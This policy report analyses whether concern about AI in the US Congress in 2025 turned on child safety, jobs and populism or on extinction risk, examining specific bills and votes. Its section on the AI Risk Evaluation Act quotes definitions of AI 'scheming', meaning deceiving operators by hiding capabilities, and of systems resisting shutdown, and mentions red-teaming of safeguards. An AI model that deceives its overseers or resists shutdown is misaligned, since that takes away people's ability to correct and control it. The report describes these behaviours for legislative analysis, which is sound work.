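# Did Congress's concern about AI in 2025 run through child safety, jobs and populism, or through extinction risk?

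## The dispute and the Congress of 2025

Republicans controlled both chambers of the 119th United States Congress, which held its first session in 2025. President Donald Trump's administration was removing federal rules on artificial intelligence (AI), but members of Congress had introduced more than a hundred bills on AI by October, according to BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm. Some of these bills would help the industry grow. Others came from members who feared what the technology might do, and people who follow Congress closely disagree about what those members feared.

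### Two accounts of the worry

On one account, members worried about near-term harms: chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant), lost jobs, fraud, and deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, video or sound). Much of this worry came with populist arguments, from the left or the right, that set ordinary people against powerful technology companies and their owners. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, described an alliance that ran from Senator Bernie Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster who once advised Trump. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, expected Congress to act because people are "worried about their jobs, their families, their kids."

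Leicht goes further in *Seductive Salience*, arguing that politicians who notice an issue growing look for a way to link it to the work they already do. In his account, this is how Sanders, who has fought corporate power for decades, came to call for a pause in AI development, and how Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican with a long record of attacking large technology companies, came to attack the AI laboratories. If he is right, a senator's warning about human extinction is weak evidence that extinction risk motivated the senator, who would probably have opposed the AI companies anyway. Leicht offers this as an interpretation and does not test it. He also grants that safety advocates reached some of these politicians early and shaped what they said.

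On the other account, Congress seriously considered extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI ends human life. (Many sources say "existential risk", which sometimes also includes a permanent loss of human control.) People who fear extinction usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work. They expect it to lead to loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer milestone, is AI that roughly matches human ability across the same range of work.

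In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, the page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* opens with the answer "An increasing number already have" and collects statements by politicians of both parties. In June, the week of a House hearing on China, Transformer's newsletter issue *Washington is waking up to AGI* credited lawmakers with an awareness "that would have been unthinkable just months ago." The office of Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, said in announcing the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that he had developed the bill in consultation with Soares.

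This account could be true even if it does not describe a majority of members, and its opponents tend to overlook a good argument for it, which is that talking about extinction wins few votes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk came last in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. A politician who saw that result and wanted votes would talk about children, so a member who talks about extinction is more likely to be speaking from conviction. The evidence for the account is weaker than this argument. The book's website collects quotations that fit but gives no count of the members who said nothing, and Transformer's writer admitted that the optimism might be "wishful thinking".

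One person can hold both kinds of concern. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Woolf that the movement skeptical of AI has "two big buckets" of concerns, one for acute harms and one for existential threats. Many concerns fall between the two. Catastrophic risk, the wider class of very large AI harms, includes mass-casualty weapons and attacks on infrastructure as well as extinction. A senator can fear that someone will use AI to design a pandemic and still regard extinction as science fiction.

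People who agree about the danger disagree about whether advocates should present catastrophic risk together with near-term harms in one bill, message or coalition, which this report calls bundling. Bundling might produce spillover, in which concern about children or jobs leads people to concern about catastrophic risk. It might instead produce dilution, in which attention or legislation goes to the near-term harms instead of catastrophic risk.

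*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the hopeful case that everyday concerns lead people to rank AI higher against other issues, which creates demand for laws that reduce the larger risks as well. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that "the kids angle" made safety a topic when Washington had been talking about beating China. In the same article, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worries about a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk. Leicht objects instead that rules for the most advanced AI need precision, which a broad, angry coalition cannot supply.

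### How a bill moves

Introducing a bill takes a member of Congress very little effort. In the House, the member submits it electronically or drops it into a wooden box, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The chamber then sends the bill to the committee that covers its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which ones to take up.

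The chair may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses testify and take members' questions, but a bill can advance without one. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting where the committee votes on changes to the bill and then on whether to report it, which means sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation. Committees rarely hold a markup on a bill they expect to fail. Subcommittees can also hold markups, but only a full committee can report a bill.

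A reported bill still has no right to a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what comes to the floor. In the Senate, members can hold a bill up with extended debate, the filibuster, and it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end one. Republicans did not have 60 seats in 2025. Both chambers must pass the same text, and if the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. There is an important exception: reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills, lets a simple majority of the Senate get past the filibuster. Republicans used a reconciliation bill to carry the state-law moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. (It had nothing to do with a pause in developing AI, which some people also call a moratorium.)

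Most bills never leave committee. The *Congressional Record*'s *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2025) counts 8,602 bills introduced between January 3 and September 30. It also records 385 bills reported by committees, fewer than one in twenty, and 37 new laws. The National Archives' list for the *119th Congress* gives 72 public laws for the whole session, including several that Trump signed in January 2026. An AI bill still in committee at the end of 2025 was therefore typical, and it could still advance in 2026 because bills remain pending for both years of a Congress.

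Proposals also become law as part of other bills, often the annual defense bill. In *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, Volden and Wiseman (2024) tracked Senate bills that got past the committee stage in the Congresses that began in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Larger packages carried 36 of these bills into law in the 2017 Congress and 102 in the 2021 Congress. Looking only at standalone bills misses these cases, some of which received little public debate.

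Congressional acts differ in how much they reveal about members' concerns. Introducing a bill is much like signing a statement. A markup takes some of a committee chair's limited time, and a recorded floor vote commits every member who votes to a position.

### The setting in 2025

The chairs who controlled that time were not trying to restrain AI companies. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain" and strongly backed the moratorium. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, focused on energy and permits for data centers. The White House was not seeking restraints either. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Trump's advisers wanted preemption (federal law overriding state law).

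Competition with China may have outweighed both kinds of worry. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) calls the AI race with China "now the dominant congressional concern". The judgment suits the politics of R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, but a comparison of two Senate hearings supports it. At a Senate Judiciary hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licenses and new regulators for AI. Two years later, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". There Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked senators for regulation in 2023, called requirements for approval before release "disastrous". *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey of members' statements that its author ran with AI models and posted in January 2026, found both parties "fixated on China" and only about 20 members who took AGI seriously.

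China complicates the dispute because members who fear AI may want to develop it faster. A member who becomes convinced that AGI is close may conclude that the United States must build it before China does.

The dates below come mainly from BGR Group and *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The date of the December markup comes from Plural Policy, a bill-tracking service.

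| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 23 | Trump signs an order that rolls back several of President Biden's AI directives |
| February | Vice President JD Vance warns against "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris |
| April | Congress passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on the removal of non-consensual intimate images, including deepfakes |
| Mid-May | House Republicans put the state-law moratorium into the budget bill |
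| Late June | A House committee on China holds a hearing at which members discuss AGI |
| July 1 | The Senate votes 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill |
| July 23 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| September | Parents of a 16-year-old who took his own life after talking with a chatbot testify in the Senate; Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill on testing advanced AI |
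| October | Senators from both parties introduce the GUARD Act, on chatbots and minors |
| December 11 | Trump signs an order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws; a House subcommittee holds its markup of children's online safety bills and advances 18 |
| December | Congress completes the annual defense act, with provisions on AI |

### What would count as evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things, so both sides could be right. Attention is what members raise in speeches, posts and questions to witnesses. Belief is what they think is likely to happen. Priority is what they bargain and vote for, particularly when they have to give something up for it. Law is what Congress enacts. People who say Congress considered extinction risk mostly point to attention and treat it as a sign of belief, while those who say its concern was about children and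 jobs mostly point to priority and law.

A member can easily rank high on one measure and low on another. Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, has said that humankind might have been better off "if we didn't discover this", and then that the race was on and the question was who would win it. He has a dark view of AI but no wish to slow it down. The bill he got through the House in December would speed up permits for construction projects. Conversely, a senator who cares about the powers of the states could vote against the moratorium without having any view on AI. Congress can also legislate with few people watching. The 2026 defense act, Lau and colleagues report, requires intelligence agencies to track how their AI models perform on safety. Individual members, especially those in the minority party, also have less control over law than over any of the other measures.

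Belief is the hardest of the four to observe, because politicians choose their words for an audience. For the article *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS sorted 256 members by their attitude to AI. Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, had told a roundtable that without serious preparation "we're going to have a revolution on our hands." NOTUS listed Min as "critical" because of this remark, and Min responded with a statement that began with AI's "tremendous innovation" and then turned to its challenges. NOTUS moved Min to "mixed", and about a dozen Democrats in all left the critical column after the editor wrote to members' offices. Min may well have meant both statements, but a researcher who had seen only one would have classified Min differently depending on which it was.

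Some statements are hard to classify even when they are complete. One politician on the list at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the machine network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, "by destroying federalism for 10 years". The sentence could go under extinction risk or states' rights, and it doesn't show which concern decided the vote.

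Acts that required some sacrifice are better evidence of what drove Congress than words are. If near-term harms drove it, bills on children should have advanced further than bills on loss of control, and members should have fought hardest for exemptions that left state child-safety laws in force. The members who spoke of extinction should mostly have been people who were already at odds with the technology companies. If extinction risk also mattered, at least some members without that history should have raised it unprompted, written duties about it into bills, and given something up to advance them. A lopsided vote such as the one on July 1 does little to show which account is right, since members could join it for any reason.

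Evidence on bundling has to come from what members did over time. If a member took up AI because of chatbots and children and later sponsored a bill on loss of control, that would be a possible case of spillover, provided that the first concern led to the second and the same advocates hadn't prompted both. Dilution is harder to detect. Members might drop a provision on catastrophic risk to save a child-safety bill, or give one subject hearing time at the expense of the other.

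## Bills on children, jobs and company liability

One way to test the two accounts is to count the bills in two published lists. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) has 82 entries for bills from 2025 and gives the stage each had reached by January 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, has 89 entries and continues into 2026. Neither list is complete. Steptoe covers only selected topics, and American Action Forum leaves out three bills that matter a great deal to this dispute: the GUARD Act on chatbots and minors, the AI LEAD Act on company liability, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI.

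### How many bills, and on what

American Action Forum sorts bills by their intent. It puts 41 under "mitigating harms", 18 under government use of AI, 15 under enabling its use, 8 under workforce development and 7 under research. At first sight this looks like a Congress worried about harm, but the biggest class is a mixed bag. Ten of the 41 bills concern foreign rivals, chip exports or terrorism. Another would let small businesses borrow money to buy AI software. The class even includes the budget bill that carried the state-law moratorium, which most people worried about AI harms opposed. (A bill on scanning cargo for fentanyl appears twice in the table, once under government use and once under enabling use.)

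Steptoe groups its 82 entries by whom they affect: 12 cover civil liberties and consumers, 16 cover developers, 8 cover employment and 46 direct federal agencies to act. Bills about children appear under three of these four headings. The table below sorts the entries by what each bill would do, counting each entry once.

| Subject | Entries | Furthest stage any bill had reached by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
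| National security, China and chip exports | 18 | Passed the House |
| Fraud and scams | 7 | Introduced |
| Children | 6 | Introduced |
| Deepfakes | 5 | Became law |
| AI's effect on jobs | 3 | Introduced |
| Loss of control | 1 | Introduced |
| Everything else (health care, copyright, standards, research and so on) | 42 | Passed the House |

Congress wrote far more bills on near-term harms than on loss of control. Children, deepfakes, fraud and jobs account for 21 entries, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act is the only entry whose description mentions loss of control. But national security has 18 entries, well ahead of the 11 on children and deepfakes, which fits R Street's judgment that the race with China was the dominant concern. American Action Forum lists four more 2025 bills on children or deepfakes, including the Kids Online Safety Act, but it also lists extra bills on chip security,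 missile defense and research ties with the Chinese military, so national security stays ahead.

These numbers depend heavily on how the bills are sorted. If the last group included every bill that could reduce catastrophic risk, whatever its sponsors had in mind, it would grow from one bill to six. The additions would be two versions of a bill directing the National Security Agency to help protect advanced AI from theft, a bill protecting employees who report dangers at AI companies, one offering prizes for research into how AI models work inside, and one requiring yearly assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI. Three of these five come from the national security group. American Action Forum has a seventh candidate, a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. A member could easily support any of these out of fear of China or terrorism without thinking about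 extinction, so the wider count is better evidence of what the bills would do than of what members believed.

The figure for jobs, by contrast, is too high. Only three of the eight entries under Steptoe's employment heading deal with AI's effect on people's jobs. The other five cover things like AI training for small firms and medical students, or the right of doctors to overrule an AI system.

### How far the bills moved

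Only one of the 82 entries, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had become law by January 2026. The act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including forgeries made with AI, and has stricter rules for images of minors. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a notice, a requirement enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

The act's Senate sponsor was Ted Cruz, the committee chair who wanted to remove restraints on AI. The two positions were compatible because the act places duties on people who publish images and platforms that host them, but places none on the developers of image generators. The act is good evidence that Congress would legislate on a near-term harm, but weak evidence that it would restrain AI companies.

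Two more of the listed bills passed the House in 2025. The one passed in July would direct the consumer product safety agency to try using AI to spot dangerous products. The one passed in November was the bill on terrorists' use of generative AI, which American Action Forum describes as covering attempts to develop or deploy weapons. That bill would require only an annual assessment, but it touches on catastrophic misuse and got further in 2025 floor votes than any bill on chatbots and children.

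In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced a package of 18 children's bills. On June 29, 2026, the full House passed a package called the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. According to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), the act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and would set many rules for other online services. Brett Guthrie, the House committee chair, had negotiated the text with the committee's senior Democrat after an earlier version advanced on party lines.

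Some opponents wanted stronger protection. Senators Maria Cantwell and Richard Blumenthal urged the House to reject the package, which lacked the Senate Kids Online Safety Act's "duty of care," a requirement to design products with children's safety in mind. A coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger state protections.

That summer, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee advanced by voice vote the Kids Online Safety Act and three bills on children and AI, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Cruz's CHATBOT Act would require family accounts that let parents oversee younger children's use of chatbots, and parental consent before a teenager could open an account. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long chatbots can store information about them.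 The third bill would require a study of AI toys.

Deepfakes are a popular subject, but bills on them have stalled even after a first success. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over intimate images made with AI. The House had not taken it up by mid-November, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. On September 30 Cruz blocked a bill from Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Supporters of another bill, which would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms, hoped in November to pass it as part of the annual defense act.

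### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced on October 28, is the bill that deals most directly with the deaths that brought parents to the Senate in September 2025. The legislative website Bill Sponsor reproduces the original text in *GUARD Act* (2025). The Judiciary Committee approved a considerably different version in April 2026, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026). The differences suggest how much regulation a united committee would accept.

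The bill would bar companies from letting anyone under 18 use an AI companion. The original definition of a companion covered any chatbot that gives human-like replies and is designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Under the approved definition, the chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction, and it must also meet at least one of two further conditions. The first is that it shows lasting affection or responds to a user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it keeps up a persistent character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". This definition clearly excludes a program that only helps with algebra, but it might still cover a general assistant that a lonely teenager confides in.

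The bill originally required everyone who used any chatbot to have an account and prove their age, and companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until users did so. The committee limited these requirements to AI companions. Under both versions, typing in a date of birth is not enough. The approved text lets companies rely on identification, or on age information that a bank, an app store or a device's operating system already holds, if that information comes from verified identification.

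The disclosure rule covers all chatbots and users of all ages. A chatbot must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and must never claim to be a human or a licensed professional such as a therapist or doctor. The committee dropped the original version's requirement for a reminder every 30 minutes.

The bill creates two criminal offenses, one covering sexual content and the other covering encouragement of suicide, self-harm or violence. Both apply to companies that know what their chatbot does or recklessly disregard it. Under the original bill, a company could commit either offense by designing or developing such a chatbot, and the second offense covered encouragement of anyone, including adults. The approved version applies only to companies that make such a chatbot publicly available, and only to harm involving minors. It also raises the maximum fine per offense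 from $100,000 to $250,000.

The US Attorney General could also bring civil suits over the ban, the age checks and the disclosures, and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations. States could keep any law that protects users at least as well. The US Attorney General could write rules to carry out the act, but the committee barred any such rule from addressing the "development, deployment, or general operation" of AI outside the act's scope. The child-safety law therefore could not gradually grow into general oversight of AI through such rules.

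Hawley's bill had five cosponsors at the start and 19 by May 2026, 13 of them Democrats and 6 Republicans. They ranged from Murphy and Welch on the left to Tom Cotton and Mike Lee on the right. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, names four supporting groups: one against sexual violence, one against sexual exploitation, the National Parents Union, and the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, praised the committee's vote as a way to stop "Big Tech's targeting of kids and teens". None of these five groups is known for work on extinction risk.

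Most of the sponsors combined child safety with populism. At the bill's launch, Murphy attacked "greedy AI companies", and Blumenthal complained that Big Tech puts profit ahead of children (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Lee later wanted to hold Big Tech accountable "for lying to our children". So far, the account based on child safety, jobs and populism describes this bill almost perfectly.

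Senator Richard Blumenthal traced the GUARD Act both to the hearing with the parents and to earlier work on AI, which included a framework for reviewing what AI can do. In remarks his office published as *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, he told the committee that he and Hawley had begun that work in 2023 because they foresaw some of the problems that had since become so graphic. He had every reason to present a tidy story in hindsight, but he and Hawley had introduced their bill on testing advanced AI only a month before the GUARD Act. For these two at least, the children's bill did not replace a concern with larger dangers.

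The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 on April 30, 2026. Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss attended. National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) describes them as among the families who had spent a year telling Congress what had happened to their children. Hawley said the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News's *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Civil liberties and privacy advocates also objected to the bill, calling its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

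The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, according to Bill Sponsor. Hawley demanded that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, hold an immediate floor vote.

### Liability for harm

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, is more general. According to Steptoe's summary, it would make developers and deployers (firms that put AI systems to use) liable for harm their systems cause to consumers or businesses, and would let the injured party sue under federal law. Foreign developers would have to name an agent to receive legal papers.

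The approach is modeled on product liability law. People injured because a car's brakes were badly designed, or because a drug lacked a necessary warning, can sue the manufacturer. They usually have to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer meant any harm. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, so the outcome of such cases against AI companies is uncertain. A federal rule could settle the question.

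A liability rule does not need to list forbidden features, because it gives companies a reason to prevent any harm they might have to pay for, whether a teenager's death or a cyberattack on a hospital. So people worried about chatbots and people worried about catastrophes could, in principle, support the same bill.

Under liability law, a company pays only after the harm has happened. It can't pay out more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to guard against a disaster that would cost far more than that, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A senator whose main fear was extinction would probably want a measure that applies before a system is released. The AI LEAD Act is therefore mostly evidence of concern about ordinary injuries, though it would also help somewhat with mid-sized catastrophes.

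In June 2025, by contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect certain AI developers from civil suits if they met its conditions.

### Jobs

On November 5, 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the main bill on job losses, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many workers they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they left empty because of it. The department could extend the requirement to some privately held companies. It would publish quarterly and annual summaries, and a fuller analysis every two years.

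The bill would produce figures but would not save jobs. The figures could be hard to interpret, since a company that cuts staff after a bad year and also buys new software has to decide how many of the cuts to attribute to AI. Some companies would prefer to blame AI so that they look modern, while others would rather not mention it. The other two bills in the group are also mild. One would study AI's effect on the workforce and improve forecasts, and the other would pay for education and training. In 2026 Warner introduced another bill that would let AI companies and their business customers voluntarily share data on how people use AI at work, according to American Action Forum.

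The political rhetoric about jobs was much stronger than the legislation. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education and labor, where Bernie Sanders was the senior minority member, published a report called *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. Its headline estimate was that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, more than half the jobs in the country.

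The staff got this figure by giving ChatGPT descriptions of occupations and asking it to estimate how much of each job AI and automation could take over. A language model can produce a plausible number for any occupation, but it has no data on what employers will do in 2035, and a different model or a differently worded question might well give a different total. The method also treats all work that machines could do as work they will do, though employers may hold back because of cost, law or their customers' preferences. The figure doesn't account for new jobs.

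The estimate doesn't establish whether the true number is large or small. The report is more useful as evidence about Congress, because its title alone shows how closely Sanders tied AI to his older fight against corporate power.

### What the counts measure

A count of bills is an imperfect measure of concern because some subjects are easier to legislate on than others, and child safety is one of the easiest. The Judiciary and Commerce Committees already handle criminal law and consumer protection, so a senator with a chatbot bill knows which committee is likely to take it. Much of the legislative text also exists already. One House bill on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for example, mainly widens a definition and removes a defense in current law. The Senate also passed a version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, which gave members a list of remedies for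 online harm to minors that most senators had already supported.

Ambrose (2026) complains in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy such remedies from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank wary of most new technology rules, and considers these remedies ineffective. Readers who think they work can still accept that they came from social media. State legislators had already introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, so congressional offices had plenty of text to borrow.

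The drafter of a bill on loss of control has much less to start from. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would create a new program in the Department of Energy, which has no long record of inspecting commercial software. Its drafters had to decide which AI systems are advanced enough to cover and what evidence would count as a warning. They also had no victims to invite, because the event they were concerned about has not happened. The families who watched the GUARD Act markup, by contrast, could describe exactly what a chatbot had said to their children.

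Difficulty therefore explains part of the gap between 11 bills and one, though it's hard to say how much. The bills on jobs suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. A duty to report layoffs is about as simple to write as an age check, people who lose their jobs are easy to find, and the labor committees have existed for generations. Yet Steptoe lists only three bills on AI's effect on jobs, compared with six on children. Something besides ease drew members to the children's bills, most likely the parents' testimony.

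Committee votes are better evidence of concern than bill introductions, but few senators want to explain a vote against protecting children from a chatbot that talks about suicide. The 22–0 vote therefore shows that the subject was politically safe as well as important. The higher fines make the vote somewhat stronger evidence, as does the industry's lobbying, if Hawley described it accurately. But by the time it voted, the committee had narrowed the age checks, removed design and development from the offenses and ruled out any wider regulation of AI.

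Comparing Hawley's own bills keeps the sponsor the same. Between September 29 and November 5, 2025, he backed one bill on liability, one on testing advanced AI, one on chatbots and minors (the GUARD Act), and one on job losses. In January 2026, Steptoe listed all four as introduced but not advanced. The GUARD Act's unanimous vote came three months later, so the bills' progress by the end of 2025 gave no reason to think that Congress preferred any of them.

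## The Hawley-Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI

Only one of the four AI bills that Hawley backed in the fall of 2025 deals with extinction. He introduced it on September 29 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department help Congress judge whether AI could become superintelligent, escape human control or "pose existential threats to humanity". The bill is probably the best legislative evidence that Congress took extinction risk seriously, but its sponsors talked to the public mostly about national security, civil liberties and jobs.

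### What the bill would require

The bill applies to AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many, so the threshold excludes ordinary business software and nearly everything a university could build. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but it's an imperfect stand-in. As Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out, engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a dangerous system could fall below the threshold. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it through a resolution that became law.

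Developers of these systems would have to take part in a new testing program at the Energy Department. The department could ask them for a system's code, training data, design details, and weights, which are the numbers a system learns in training. The weights are the most sensitive of these, because a thief who has them can run a copy of the system.

A developer that didn't comply could not release its system (even as open source), sell it, or give anyone outside the company access to it. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million over a year. According to Biometric Update, this is enough that even the largest companies would not treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Companies with revenues in the tens of billions might still do so, although the bill sets no maximum fine.

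The bill is less strict than some early accounts suggested. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a system would have to meet safety criteria before release. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* describes a requirement for "testing and approval". But the bill sets no safety standard and does not expressly allow the department to refuse a system that tests badly. The ban on deployment applies to developers who stay out of the program or withhold information. On the face of it, a company could release a system that a government report had described as dangerous.

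In practice the department might have more power than that. The bill doesn't define what participating in the program involves, and it sets no deadline for finishing a test. An Energy Secretary who wanted to delay a release could argue that the developer had not finished participating.

The department would have 90 days to set up the program. It would run standardized and classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", the bill's term for the harms it covers. Red teams would try to get around the system's safeguards as a skilled criminal or spy would. Outside evaluators would take part where feasible. The developer would get a formal report of the risks, and the department would work out how to contain a system that went wrong.

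The department would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence in case it "seems likely to arise". These could include "potential nationalization", an option rarely found in Republican bills on any subject.

The department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill's enactment. The plan would recommend standards and licensing requirements and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. It would also assess how close the tested systems were to superintelligence and whether they posed existential risks. The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

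So the bill's binding duties concern information, and its parts on superintelligence provide only for study and advice. A senator who thought superintelligence was unlikely could still support the bill to get an informed answer. Support would therefore be weaker evidence that a senator thought superintelligence was likely than the bill's dramatic language might suggest.

### The harms it names

The bill's definition of an adverse AI incident has five main entries, plus attempts to cause any of them. The table lists them beside Hawley's and Blumenthal's statements in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office.

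| Harm | Definition in the bill | The senators' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control scenario | Seven kinds of behavior, any one of which is enough | No mention |
| Risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, terrorist organization or other adversary of the US government | Existing federal lists of adversaries and terrorist organizations | Hawley mentions national security |
| Threat to critical infrastructure | An existing statute | Blumenthal mentions infrastructure |
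| Significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets | None | Both mention civil liberties and labor; neither mentions competition |
| Scheming | Deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding true capabilities | No mention |

Loss of control and the labor market therefore appear in the same short list, as if they were the same kind of harm. The bill's opening section also mixes them, warning of risks to security, public safety, civil liberties and labor markets as AI approaches human ability "in virtually all domains". The bill doesn't mention children, although parents had testified to the Senate about chatbots that same month.

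The bill describes some of these harms in much more detail than others. It defines loss of control, scheming and superintelligence separately, but never explains what would count as eroding a healthy labor market. The entry on the labor market also lists civil liberties and competition, and joins the three with "and". This suggests that a single incident would have to damage all three, which is probably a drafting mistake.

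The testing program is also better suited to detecting dangerous behavior in AI systems than to predicting job losses. A red team with full access to a system might find out whether the system tries to disable its shutdown switch, but it would learn much less about how many accountants will lose their jobs, because that depends on what employers decide. Hawley's bill with Mark Warner on reporting layoffs, introduced five weeks later, is a more sensible way to find that out. The Risk Evaluation Act reads like a bill about catastrophic risk with an added clause on jobs and liberties, and it would work in much the same way without that clause.

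However, the bill defines its key terms loosely. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that resists shutdown, but also one that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, such as a customer-service chatbot that starts giving legal advice. The department could therefore report many such scenarios that have nothing to do with humanity losing control of AI.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broader than the usual one. A system must be able to work independently for long stretches, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human oversight. Because a system need only match humans in those domains, the definition would include some systems that most researchers would call AGI.

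### How the senators presented it

The press release describes a program for tracking safety concerns about "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections". Hawley repeats that phrase in his statement and blames "Big Tech companies" for risks that "grow unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal accuses AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market and wants a federal body to watch for threats to "infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties". Neither statement mentions superintelligence or extinction. Reason reports that Hawley put American jobs first on X and promised to ensure that "AI works for Americans, not the other way around."

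Before the launch, the sponsors shared a memo with Axios that gave "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as examples of adverse incidents, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported the bill's clause on existential threats. Anyone who followed the subject could learn what was in the bill, but a voter who saw only the senators' public statements would have thought it was about jobs, security and corporate carelessness.

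Biometric Update goes further and reports that the two senators argue for contemplating extreme scenarios as a feature of the bill. That would be valuable evidence of what they believed, but the article quotes neither senator saying this. It also says both argue that there is still an appetite in both parties for tackling the biggest AI risks, which closely follows a line Axios had written as its own observation.

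### Why the emphasis differed

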